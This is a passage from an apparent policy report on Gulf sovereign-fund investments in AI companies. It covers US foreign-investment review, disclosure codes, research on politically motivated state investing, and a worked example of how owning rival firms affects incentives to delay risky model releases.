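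The stake could affect whether the US government restrains AI companies, even without any bargain over chips. The government can limit exports and order companies to withdraw models, and in future it might require them to slow down. A president whose family has received $187 million from an investor with large AI interests has a private reason to avoid limits that would hurt that investor. A developer can't protect itself from this by refusing Gulf money or denying MGX a board seat. But no decision about restraint is known to have depended on the stake, and Trump has many other reasons to oppose limits on AI.

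On 14 August 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave preliminary approval to a bank that would issue USD1. *Implications of the National Trust Bank Charter for World Liberty Trust Co* (Schleifer, 2026) reports that the OCC responded to concerns about foreign money by stating that investors in World Liberty Financial, Inc. would have no investment in the bank or control over it. The OCC also required three indirect investors in the bank's parent company to commit in writing to remaining passive, and Eric Trump signed one of these commitments. According to Ledger Insights, the investors agreed not to seek board seats, influence management or use confidential information, and to let management vote any holding above 9.9 percent. MGX may have made similar commitments to Anthropic or OpenAI, but none is public.

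## What US foreign-investment review checks

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can make a foreign investor in an AI company promise to stay passive. The Treasury chairs it, and the departments of Defense, Commerce, State and Justice are among its members. It may consider only how a foreign investment affects US national security.

### How a review works

Most filings are voluntary. The companies can submit a full notice, which the committee has 45 days to review and up to 45 more to investigate, or a shorter declaration, which it must answer within 30 days. If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order the investor to sell. CFIUS describes these steps in its annual report for 2025.

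Companies file voluntarily with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) because clearance normally protects them from a second review. If they don't file, the committee can still examine the deal after it closes. In 2025 it found thousands of possible deals that nobody had filed, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) expected AI infrastructure, including data centres, to attract disproportionate attention in 2026.

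### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as major spending, closing a research site or dismissing senior managers. Even an investor with a small stake can have this power. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives several hypothetical examples.

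| Voting stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | Appoints one of seven directors and has standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | Has promised irrevocably to stay passive, but can block certain deals that favour majority investors | No |

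A separate category covers investments that fall short of control, but only in sensitive businesses. FindLaw lists three kinds: companies that develop critical technologies, companies that run certain critical infrastructure, and companies that hold sensitive personal data about US citizens. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a stake in such a business if it gives the investor any of the following:

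- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

The definition sets no minimum size. MGX's 15 percent stake in TikTok's US business, which came with one of seven board seats, closely resembles the 13 percent example. The stake probably doesn't give MGX control, but CFIUS could normally review it because TikTok holds Americans' personal data. The "purely financial" stake that Amodei wanted to sell Gulf investors in 2025 would include none of the three rights, so CFIUS would have no authority over it.

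The third right is the most relevant to restraint because it covers decisions about the "use, development, acquisition, or release" of critical technologies. Under *31 C.F.R. § 800.229 Involvement*, a right to advise on a decision counts as involvement, even if the investor never uses it. If MGX had a right to be consulted before OpenAI postponed a model, and the model counted as a critical technology, CFIUS could review MGX's stake. But the right has to come from the investment. A fund chairman's ability to phone OpenAI's chief executive probably doesn't count, since a large customer could make the same call.

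### Whether an AI developer is a sensitive business

CFIUS defines critical technologies by reference to export controls. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models extended those controls to AI models themselves, a step Mayer Brown called unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order relied on a law about emerging and foundational technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. CFIUS's definition cites the same law, so the two models probably counted as critical technologies while the controls applied, though this reading is untested.

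The large AI developers probably qualify anyway through their users' data, because people tell chatbots about their health and finances. It is less clear that data centres qualify, because the government's 2020 list of critical infrastructure includes them only where undersea cables come ashore. CFIUS could still review a purchase like that of Aligned if the deal gave a foreign investor control.

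### When an investor has to file

Two rules make filing compulsory, normally at least 30 days before the deal closes. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets out both.

One rule aimed at state investors applies when a foreign government has a "substantial interest" in an investor that acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines these as at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor and at least 25 percent of the votes in the business. If a general partner runs the fund, the first threshold applies to the government's share of the general partner. MGX probably meets the first threshold, since Mubadala appears to own half of it, but it falls far short of the second.

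To get 25 percent of Anthropic's general vote, MGX would need just over half of the Class A shares. Those shares make up about two thirds of the company, so half of them would have cost roughly $500 billion at the offer price, more than the $385 billion Mubadala manages in total. The rule written for state investors therefore doesn't apply to any known Gulf stake in a frontier AI company.

The other rule applies to a stake of any size if the company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor, and the investor gets control or one of the three rights above. A fund with a 1 percent stake and a board observer might have to file. The rule depends on the technology's status when the parties commit to the deal, so the June order could not have made filing compulsory for investors in Anthropic's May round, which had closed two weeks earlier. Under the 2020 text, the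 fine for not filing could equal the value of the transaction.

A government can also invest through someone else's fund. In one of the eCFR's examples, a foreign investor in a fund that owns part of an American company also sits on the fund's advisory board. CFIUS can't review that indirect stake as long as the investor doesn't control the fund, receive technical information from the company or take part in the company's decisions.

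CFIUS can waive the filing rule for a state investor that has cooperated with it before and shows that no foreign government directs its investments. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2025. MGX would find it hard to make that case because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### The conditions CFIUS can set

CFIUS adopted conditions or protective measures for 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, and at the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, including those from earlier years. Some conditions limited the technical information that a company could share with its investor. Others put a government-approved director or security officer inside the company, placed the investor's votes in a trust, or required approval before the investor could increase its stake. Such conditions could greatly limit a state shareholder's access to an AI company's model weights and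 research plans.

Some CFIUS conditions restricted communication between the company and the investor. Such a condition on an AI company could stop a fund from lobbying managers against a delay, but the managers could still guess what the fund wanted.

CFIUS has also imposed conditions requiring companies to guarantee continued supplies to the US government for a set period. An AI company that had given such a guarantee would find it harder to withdraw a model it had come to consider dangerous.

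The law firm O'Melveny advises clients to consider whether the US government might ask for a stake in the business, or for consent rights over its strategy, as a condition of approval. Either would increase the US government's influence over the company, even though the review is meant to limit a foreign government's influence. The firm also says officials could use a review as leverage in trade talks with the investor's home country. This advice is precautionary and doesn't show that any of these things has happened to an AI company.

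### Known reviews of Gulf investors

CFIUS must keep filings secret, including the fact that they exist, so it is unclear whether CFIUS has reviewed any Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The companies and their investors are free to publish what they filed, so MGX could say whether its own stakes were reviewed.

Two reviews involving AI chip companies have become public. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7, Saudi Aramco's venture fund, sell its shares in Rain AI, a start-up that Sam Altman had also backed. In the other case, G42 and the American chip designer Cerebras notified CFIUS of G42's plan to buy more Cerebras shares, then changed the deal so that G42 would get non-voting shares. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

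Limiting G42 to non-voting stock in Cerebras did not remove the influence it could have as a customer. G42 had provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, and a customer that important can influence a company's plans without owning any shares.

CFIUS counted 61 notices from UAE investors between 2023 and 2025, more than from any other country except China, which had 87. Saudi Arabia had ten and Qatar five. These totals count a deal twice if the parties withdrew and refiled it. In 2025, UAE investors accounted for eight of the filings involving critical technology companies, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar had one each. The figures don't include how many of these companies develop AI.

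### Faster review for trusted investors

In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. To use it, they would have to show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries (Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*). The Treasury began piloting this process, the Known Investor Program, in mid-2025. It chose a few investors who file often and come from different regions, and has kept their names confidential (CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*).

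Under the CFIUS Known Investor Program, investors give the Treasury detailed information about themselves in advance, so that CFIUS has less to ask when they propose a deal. Joining won't remove the duty to file or guarantee approval, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The programme was still a pilot in September 2026, when a US official expected it to start the following year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

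No Gulf fund is known to be in the Known Investor pilot, though Abu Dhabi's funds file often enough to be obvious candidates. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the proposed criteria, which include a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through ownership, staff and suppliers. G42's announced break with China should help Abu Dhabi's funds show limited ties, while Prosperity7's investments in Zhipu and other Chinese companies could count against Aramco's funds. The criteria don't cover an investor's views on AI development, so a fund that wanted every AI company to move as fast as possible could meet them all.

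### Voluntary disclosure under the Santiago Principles

CFIUS examines one deal at a time, while the voluntary Santiago Principles of 2008 are meant to cover a fund's overall conduct. Member funds publish assessments of how well they follow the 24 principles, including the one on disclosing non-financial aims.

Outsiders can compare QIA's claim to ignore politics with what the fund does. If documents later showed that it had accepted a worse price for shares in return for a data centre in Qatar, critics could point to the contradiction.

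Funds grade themselves against the code and face no penalty for a generous grade. Vittori and Kumar (2024), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, warned that these funds are vulnerable to corruption and other governance problems where transparency requirements are weak. The code also covers sovereign wealth funds, and companies such as MGX and Humain probably don't count. Mubadala's self-assessment reveals little about what MGX asks of OpenAI.

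The principle on shareholder votes is poorly suited to the problem of restraint. Its disclosure rule now applies to holdings in Anthropic and SpaceX, which are listed, but not yet to those in OpenAI. Under the same principle, however, funds should use their votes to protect the financial value of their investments. A fund that voted against an expensive safety delay could correctly say it was protecting the value of its shares. The code was written out of concern that states would sacrifice profit for politics, but opposing a delay may serve both.

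### Suspending the votes of state-owned shares

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt proposed a stricter rule in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance* (2008). Shares in an American company would lose their voting rights when a foreign state-controlled investor bought them, and regain those rights when the investor sold them to a private buyer. Nobody would have to work out the investor's motives. A fund that wanted only returns would lose little, because the next owner would be paying for a share with a vote. A fund that wanted to influence the company would have less reason to buy.

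Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which suggests that investors would tolerate a rule requiring such shares. But the rule would change very little for the Gulf stakes in AI companies. MGX would lose at most about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's general vote, and PIF about 0.3 percent of SpaceX's.

A rule for state-controlled investors also needs a test of control, and control is difficult to determine in the Gulf. PIF owns part of Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding, and it is unclear whether the money behind Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty was his own or the state's. A ruler could avoid a rule that covered only official funds by investing through a private company, but extending the rule to every company with royal connections would suspend the votes of some investors with no political aim.

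Suspending some shareholders' votes also gives the others more power. Suppose a founder has 40 percent of a company's votes and a state fund has 20 percent. If the fund's votes are suspended, the founder has 40 of the remaining 80, or half. That would help the founder override other shareholders, whether the founder wanted to pause development against their wishes or to ignore their concerns about safety. The rule would also suspend the votes of funds such as Norway's, which votes openly on how companies are run.

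### Influence that none of the three prevents

The table compares the three approaches by the ways an investor can influence a company.

| Source of influence | CFIUS review | Santiago Principles | Suspended votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Can limit or remove both | Funds disclose their approach to voting in listed companies | Removes votes, but not a seat granted by contract |
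| Access to information | Can restrict it | Little protection against a fund passing information to its government | No effect |
| Deals tied to the investment | Can set conditions if the investment itself is open to review | Funds disclose non-financial aims | No effect |
| The company's need for more money | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row follows from the rule that CFIUS needs a transaction to review. An investor that threatens to stay out of the next funding round hasn't made one. When OpenAI was short of buyers for its shares in late October 2026, an Emirati investor could have hinted that it would no longer invest if a model were delayed, without acquiring a vote, a seat or any technical information. Suspending the investor's votes wouldn't have helped either, because its power came from shares it had not yet bought.

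US foreign-investment review is also hard to apply to data centre agreements abroad. G42 is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Because the site is not a foreign investment in the United States, the US government controls it mainly through export licences for chips.

None of the three approaches requires anyone to find out whether an investor discourages restraint. One factor that CFIUS must weigh is US leadership in technologies that matter for security, which would even favor an investor that helped an American developer move faster. CFIUS may also consider anything else it finds appropriate, so a future administration could treat a rushed AI model as a threat to national security. It would then have to establish that the danger came from the foreign investment, which would require evidence that the company would have waited without that investment.

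## Research on whether sovereign wealth funds invest for political ends

Economists can seldom tell from a single deal whether a state bought shares for profit or for politics, so they have compared hundreds or thousands of deals, looking for patterns that the pursuit of returns would not explain. Several studies found little difference between what sovereign wealth funds buy and what mutual funds and other private managers buy. The main studies that did find a difference cover deals from before the AI boom, and most of them examine listed companies.

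### Funds with politicians in their management

In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar studied 2,662 deals that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. About a quarter of the funds had politicians in their management. Those funds made 45 percent of their deals in their home country, compared with 31 percent for the others. Funds that relied mainly on outside managers made only 8 percent at home. After giving larger deals more weight and controlling for the use of outside managers, the researchers found that a deal was 41 percentage points more likely to be domestic when the fund had politicians in its management.

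Investing at home can be good policy if local banks neglect promising companies. To test whether funds were filling that gap, Bernstein and colleagues looked at price-earnings ratios, which show how much investors are paying for each dollar of a company's annual profit. Funds with politicians bought into industries whose ratios were about 4 higher, where the average was 25.6. Over the next year, the ratios in those industries fell by about 4 percentage points relative to the rest. Funds with outside managers showed the opposite pattern on both measures. The politicians seem to have bought into fashionable industries rather than ones that banks had overlooked.

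Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate cause from effect, so their study doesn't show that politicians caused these investment patterns. A government that creates a fund to develop its own economy will probably want politicians to run it, and that fund would invest at home no matter who ran it.

The study is also a better guide to Asian funds than to Gulf ones. Asian funds made about three quarters of the deals, and the researchers counted politicians in the management of only two of the 15 Middle Eastern funds. That number is strangely low, given that rulers' relatives or ministers sit on the boards of Mubadala and QIA today. The researchers relied on profiles that a bank and a data company published in 2008, and recorded only whether politicians were present.

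If the pattern does hold in the Gulf, MGX and neighbouring funds would buy AI shares when AI was in fashion, which requires no wish to influence anybody. They would also favour projects at home, such as the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. The state's aims would then mostly affect a company's negotiations over sites, and much less its decisions about whether to delay a model.

### Relations between governments

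The choice of country could also reveal political motives. Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), in *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment*, used a two-stage model to separate whether funds invested in a country from how much they invested. Political relations helped explain where funds invested but mattered less for the amounts.

Based on earlier research on foreign direct investment, Knill and colleagues expected money to flow between friendly countries, but they found that sovereign funds preferred countries with which their governments had weaker relations. A government might be using its fund to improve a poor relationship. Or the fund might be diversifying without any political aim, since a state's closest relations are often with neighbours that have similar economies, and an oil exporter gains little protection by investing in another oil exporter.

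*Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity* is closer to the AI cases because it includes unlisted companies. It covers 50 funds' investments in 903 firms between 1984 and 2009. Funds were more likely to choose an unlisted company over a listed one when their government had weak relations with the company's country.

The Gulf's AI investments don't fit this pattern well. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia depend on the United States for security, and they put most of their AI money there. The pattern is an average across dozens of funds, so it can still hold overall while being a poor guide to these three states. Nearly all the frontier companies that were willing to sell them shares are also in the United States, so politics could have had little effect on which country they chose.

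### How share prices respond to a state buyer

When a fund announces that it has bought shares in a listed company, the share price usually moves. An event study estimates how much of the movement came from the news. Researchers measure how closely the share normally follows the whole market, then subtract the change they would have expected that day. The remainder, called the abnormal return, reflects what other investors think the purchase will do to the company's value.

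In *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) analyzed 227 purchases and 45 sales by sovereign funds and found that share prices rose when the funds bought and fell when they sold. The response grew with the size of the stake up to a point and then shrank. They explained this pattern as a trade-off, because a state shareholder can monitor managers and lobby governments on the company's behalf, but a very large one might divert the company's assets or business to itself.

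For a company such as OpenAI, the lobbying benefit could include help with permits, electricity or chips. But a price rise after a state fund invests doesn't by itself distinguish states from other buyers, because prices tend to rise when any large institution invests.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 investments by 19 sovereign funds, worth $352 billion, with 5,975 by private financial firms from the same countries. Over the three days around the announcement, the target company's share price rose by an average of 0.84 percent for the state purchases with usable data and 4.82 percent for the private ones.

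Most of that gap came from the kind of company the funds bought shares in. The median company in the state sample had assets of $3.5 billion, compared with less than $100 million in the private sample, and a modest purchase has less effect on a large company. Norway's fund also pulled the state average down, since it made about two fifths of the state purchases and bought an average of 0.34 percent of each company. Without Norway, the average response to the state funds' purchases was 2.38 percent.

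After adjusting for differences between companies and deals, Bortolotti and colleagues still found a gap of 1.31 percentage points, which they called the sovereign wealth fund discount. They considered three explanations of how state funds behave as shareholders, each with a different prediction about large stakes and board seats.

| Account of state funds | Price response compared with a private buyer | Effect of a larger stake or a board seat |
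|---|---|---|
| They supervise managers better than private investors do | Higher | Raises it further |
| They pursue their government's political aims | Lower | Lowers it further |
| They stay passive to avoid political trouble | Lower | Narrows the gap |

The discount was larger when funds under tight government control bought larger stakes, and when a fund took a board seat. Both results support the political explanation over the passive one. In the three years after a state fund invested, companies also had weaker profitability and sales growth than those with private buyers, especially when a fund under tight government control held a large stake.

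These results show what investors feared and what happened afterwards, but the researchers did not observe any fund giving an order. Funds might also have chosen companies already heading for trouble in ways the adjustment missed. In an earlier study of 417 investments, Kotter and Lel thought the price response was about the same as for other institutional investors. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own method of comparing similar purchases.

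Their sample includes the Gulf funds discussed here, and they rate each fund's political control from zero to three using a 2008 survey of fund governance. QIA scored three and Mubadala 2.5. But Mubadala had not put a director on the board of any company in the sample, even though its stakes averaged 34 percent. Across all funds, only 7 percent of foreign purchases came with a board seat, compared with 29 percent of similar purchases by private investors. At home, the state funds took seats more often than private investors did. Their reluctance to take seats abroad looks like caution about how foreign governments would react, and it makes MGX's seat on the board of TikTok's US business unusual for a Gulf fund.

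### The General Electric venture

Bortolotti and colleagues give an example that resembles the AI deals more closely than their average results do. In 2009 Mubadala disclosed a stake of about 0.6 percent in General Electric and said it wanted to become one of the ten largest shareholders. The next year the two launched a joint finance company in Abu Dhabi, each committing the same amount. A newspaper at the time described the venture as a cornerstone of the emirate's plan to build a financial sector and train its citizens to work in it.

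The credit rating agency Moody's later judged the venture's profitability modest. Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that General Electric had apparently agreed to it in return for Mubadala's capital. This is an inference, and General Electric could have entered the venture for ordinary commercial reasons. But if they are right, Mubadala's stake helped Abu Dhabi get a business it wanted at home, even though the stake was too small to affect any vote. OpenAI's agreements with G42's subsidiary sixteen years later raise the same suspicion.

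### Companies that give to US campaigns

An investor could also affect restraint by changing the law instead of the company. US law bars foreign governments from contributing to election campaigns, but a foreign fund can own shares in a politically active American company.

Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017), in *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process*, compared American companies' campaign contributions before and after a sovereign fund invested. The funds were more likely to invest in companies already involved in campaign finance, and those companies contributed more after the investment. In a release carried by Newswise, Calluzzo described the results as "some of the first evidence consistent with political motives" for such investments in the United States.

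The evidence on campaign contributions is consistent with sovereign wealth funds seeking political influence, but does not establish it. Companies that contribute to campaigns tend to be large and heavily regulated, and a fund might choose them for their size. Contributions could rise after the investment because the company was growing, or because its managers expected opposition in Washington to their new shareholder. To show influence, a researcher would need to find that contributions shifted towards supporting candidates or laws that the fund's government preferred. In AI, the equivalent could be a developer that began to oppose a safety-testing law it had supported before a Gulf fund invested.

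### The Iran war as a test

In 2026 a war suddenly gave the Gulf states other uses for their money. It began on 28 February with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Times Kuwait's *25 billion surge Gulf sovereign funds defy conflict pressures in Q1 2026* cites a World Bank forecast that the region's growth would fall from 4.4 percent to 1.3 percent, and puts tourism losses at $32 billion.

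About two months into the war, Patterson warned in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that Gulf governments might bring money home to cover deficits, defence and repairs, and that American technology companies would then have to borrow more to pay for AI. She saw no other sovereign investors of similar size and habits to replace the Gulf funds. She expected their investment to shrink rather than collapse, and the early signs she cited were small, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to stop financing the LIV golf league.

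The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster pace than their average for the previous five years (Semafor, *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war*, 2026). Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of the year, almost half of it in the United States (Semafor, *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year*, 2026). In October, Martin reported a forecast of $136 billion for the full year, the second-highest on record (*Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, 2026). To reach it, the funds would have to invest $82 billion in the second half, about one and a half times as much as in the first.

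All these totals come from one consultancy, Global SWF. They count purchases but not sales, so a fund that sold old holdings to raise cash while buying new ones would still look active. The first-half total also includes deals from before the war, such as the xAI round, and doesn't separate AI from other investments. Global SWF's 2025 figures did separate out AI and digital technology. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) reports that Mubadala invested $12.9 billion in them, Kuwait's fund $6 billion and QIA $4 billion.

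The individual deals are therefore the better test for AI, and they support the same conclusion. After the war began, MGX invested in OpenAI and bought more of Anthropic, QIA joined Anthropic's May round, and PIF reportedly ordered at least $1 billion of SpaceX shares. MGX also finished raising its first fund during the war. Because so much of the fund's money came from outside investors, it could keep buying even if the government needed its own cash. Nobody knows how much more these investors would have bought in peacetime.

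### Differences between the three states

QIA was the only large Gulf fund that slowed its investing during the war, by about $2 billion a quarter, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war*. Abu Dhabi promotes itself through that site, so it may have had an interest in reporting a neighbour's difficulty. But the claim is consistent with Patterson's account that the war had deepened deficits in Qatar and Saudi Arabia, while the UAE still had a surplus, though a smaller one.

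Saudi Arabia was already shifting its investment toward the domestic economy. In April PIF's governor announced that international investments would fall from 30 percent of the portfolio to 20 percent. If the fund stays at $925 billion, that is about $90 billion less invested abroad. Patterson considered the cut a structural change rather than a response to the war. PIF's stake in SpaceX was worth $23 billion at the end of September, which would be about an eighth of the foreign portfolio after the cut. PIF also put $6.1 billion into emerging markets after the war began. The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) named PIF and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest fund, as the only two funds that preferred China and other emerging markets to the United States.

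Abu Dhabi can divide the work among several funds. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October 2026 analysis from a Washington institute, describes how L'imad, a fund of about $300 billion chaired by the crown prince, plans to spend billions on ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. ADIA has almost no investments at home. With L'imad building a way around the strait, the government had no need to pull MGX out of American AI to pay for security. The ports also show that these funds do serve plainly strategic aims. Mason's *The Power of Capital*, a policy report on the region's defence industries, describes an even closer connection between funds and security policy, in which Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all use sovereign money to build up military suppliers.

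The need for cash seems to have affected how quickly some funds invested, but it had little visible effect on their AI investments. The reason is less clear. AI shares were rising for most of the year, which would have been reason enough to hold them. But the Gulf states also needed American protection more than before, and investing in companies that Washington cared about was one way to stay in favour. *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in August that the fund had more than 80 direct investments in the United States. Purely commercial aims or a government's fear for its security could each have led to that portfolio.

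*Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026) described renewed fighting at the start of September that was still holding back the three states' plans to earn more from industries other than oil. A long war combined with a fall in AI shares would be a harder test than the spring was.

### What carries over to AI companies

The older studies are most useful for judging influence through votes and board seats. They suggest that political owners do the most damage when they hold large stakes or appoint directors. The median state purchase in Bortolotti and colleagues' sample was 1.2 percent of the company, in the same range as the Gulf's stakes in AI developers, and none of those stakes is known to carry a board seat. On this evidence, other shareholders have very little reason to worry about MGX's shares in Anthropic.

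Only about 13 percent of the state purchases in that sample put new capital into the company. In most of the others, the fund bought existing shares, so the company received nothing and had no reason to fear that the fund would stay away next time. OpenAI, by contrast, raised money twice in 2026 and was still short of its target in December. The study can't show how managers behave when they are asking for money, because most of the companies in it weren't asking for any.

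Sovereign funds made 49 percent of their purchases during banking crises, compared with 4 percent for private investors. Part of the difference is because the sample of sovereign fund deals includes more from after 2008. Even so, it supports the idea that state funds keep buying when others have stopped and a company most needs the money, as the UAE group did in OpenAI's autumn round.

Another gap is that Bortolotti and colleagues counted purchases only by sovereign funds and companies they majority-owned. That rule would cover Humain, a fund's subsidiary, but probably not G42, which is not a fund and isn't known to be majority-owned by one. Both companies have the interests of an owner as well as those of a supplier or customer. The General Electric case suggests that this combination matters, but one case can't show how often a small investment leads to a deal at home.

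The largest difference is that the studies treat lower share prices, profits and sales growth as signs of political influence, on the assumption that governments make companies do unprofitable things. A fund that pressed an AI company to release a model early might increase the company's sales. Now that Anthropic is listed, a researcher could run an event study on the next Gulf purchase of its shares. If investors expected the new shareholder to discourage release delays, the price might well rise, and the researcher would record the purchase as good for the company.

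## Whether state shareholders make restraint harder or easier

A Gulf fund with shares in an AI company could encourage it to slow down or discourage it from doing so. Much depends on what else the fund owns. A shareholder wants its company to win, but if it also owns shares in a rival, it bears part of any damage the two companies do to each other.

### Three views of a state shareholder

Some critics think state shareholders make restraint harder because they bring national aims into a race that competition already drives. Rose's warning about funds run as tools of economic nationalism and Amodei's worry about soft power are consistent with this view. The argument is strongest when a law slows every company equally. An investor who wants returns can accept such a law, since none of its companies loses ground to the others. A state that has built its economic plans on AI may still object,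 because the law delays those plans. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that the chief executive of G42 wants the country to sell intelligence instead of energy, in which case a limit on AI would also limit the country's exports.

Sheikh Tahnoon's overlapping offices support the same view. The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) reported that Tahnoon, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, led a council meeting in June 2026 that reviewed the first-quarter performance of Abu Dhabi's biggest funds. But an owner interested in returns would also review quarterly performance.

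Mubadala and QIA have both published statements saying they behave like other investors, and their purchases alongside American investors mostly support this. No Gulf fund is known to have opposed a delay. If the funds do behave like other investors, Gulf money adds only ordinary corporate pressure, which a law binding every company would address.

An investor with no political aims can still speed up the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by funding the companies in it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on how many companies are competing. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more companies raises both speed and risk. MGX's backing of several developers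 may help keep more of them in the race, though in 2026 most could have found the money elsewhere.

The remaining view is that state shareholders could make restraint easier, because they are patient and own several rivals. This view rests more on economic theory than on anything a Gulf fund has done. Patience makes little difference when a delay is short. An investor who requires 10 percent a year loses about $12 million when a $1 billion gain arrives six weeks late, and one who requires 5 percent loses about half that. After a three-year pause, the same gain would be worth $751 million to the first investor and $864 million to the second, so a patient owner has noticeably less to lose from a long pause. However, an owner who plans over decades may also care more about which company dominates in the end, which is a reason to race.

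Unlike a pension fund, a state also has a population that an AI disaster could harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, a government might want restraint for reasons unrelated to its shares, and the shares would give it another way to ask the company for it.

### An invented race between two companies

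The example below uses invented figures to make the argument about owning rivals easier to check. A state owns 2 percent of each of two AI companies, A and B, and each company decides whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it.

| Choice | Value of A | Value of B | Both together | The state's 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $600 billion | $600 billion | $1,200 billion | $24 billion |
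| Only A races | $800 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $18 billion |
| Both race | $300 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion | $12 billion |

A gains $200 billion by racing, whether or not B races. If B races, A is worth $300 billion if it races too and $100 billion if it holds back. B faces the same choice, so both race, and each ends up with half of what it would have had if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

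An owner with equal stakes in both companies is worse off when A races alone, because A gains $200 billion and B loses $500 billion. Suppose A's manager counts each dollar of B's value as worth *w* dollars of A's. The manager then holds back once *w* reaches 0.4, the point at which 500*w* equals 200. The threshold is the same if B is already racing, because joining in still adds $200 billion to A's value and takes $500 billion from B's.

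By the same arithmetic, an owner with unequal stakes prefers A to hold back if its stake in B is at least 40 percent as large as its stake in A. MGX has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so it may meet that condition for some pairs of companies, though the sizes of its stakes aren't public. QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's state investors own SpaceX shares but have no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. A state with 2 percent of A and nothing in B would gain $4 billion if A raced alone, so this argument for restraint hardly applies to Saudi Arabia.

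It also depends on there being no strong competitor outside the owner's portfolio. Suppose a third company keeps racing and takes customers from any company that waits. If holding back would then leave A and B worth less than $450 billion each, their combined value would be below the $900 billion they would be worth if one of them raced, so the owner would want one of them to race. Google and the Chinese developers could be such competitors.

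### What a small stake does to a state's motives

If A races alone, the companies' joint value falls by $300 billion, and the state in the example loses 2 percent of that, or $6 billion. It would still prefer A to race if it expected a strategic benefit worth more than $6 billion, such as earlier access to a model for its government or a stronger position in talks with Washington.

A $6 billion gain is not a high bar for the UAE. Its economy produces roughly $500 billion a year, so raising output by a little over 1 percent for one year would be enough. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE costs $30 billion, five times that gain.

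A state's loss would be proportional to its stake. If A raced alone, a state with 20 percent of both companies would lose $60 billion, and one with 0.2 percent would lose $600 million. A small stake therefore does little to offset a state's other motives, although it also gives the state little power to act on them. A large stake would give the state more power over the companies and a stronger financial reason to want restraint.

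The state's other motives don't necessarily favour racing. A government that feared a disaster would also care much more about that than about $6 billion. A race in America may not give a Gulf state the strategic benefit it wants, either. Since the US government's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models, Abu Dhabi has had to consider that it could help pay to develop a model sooner and then be unable to use it.

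### Evidence from airlines

The example assumes that a manager cares about a rival's value because a shareholder does. The best-known evidence on this comes from American airlines, where a few large investment firms own shares in most of the competitors.

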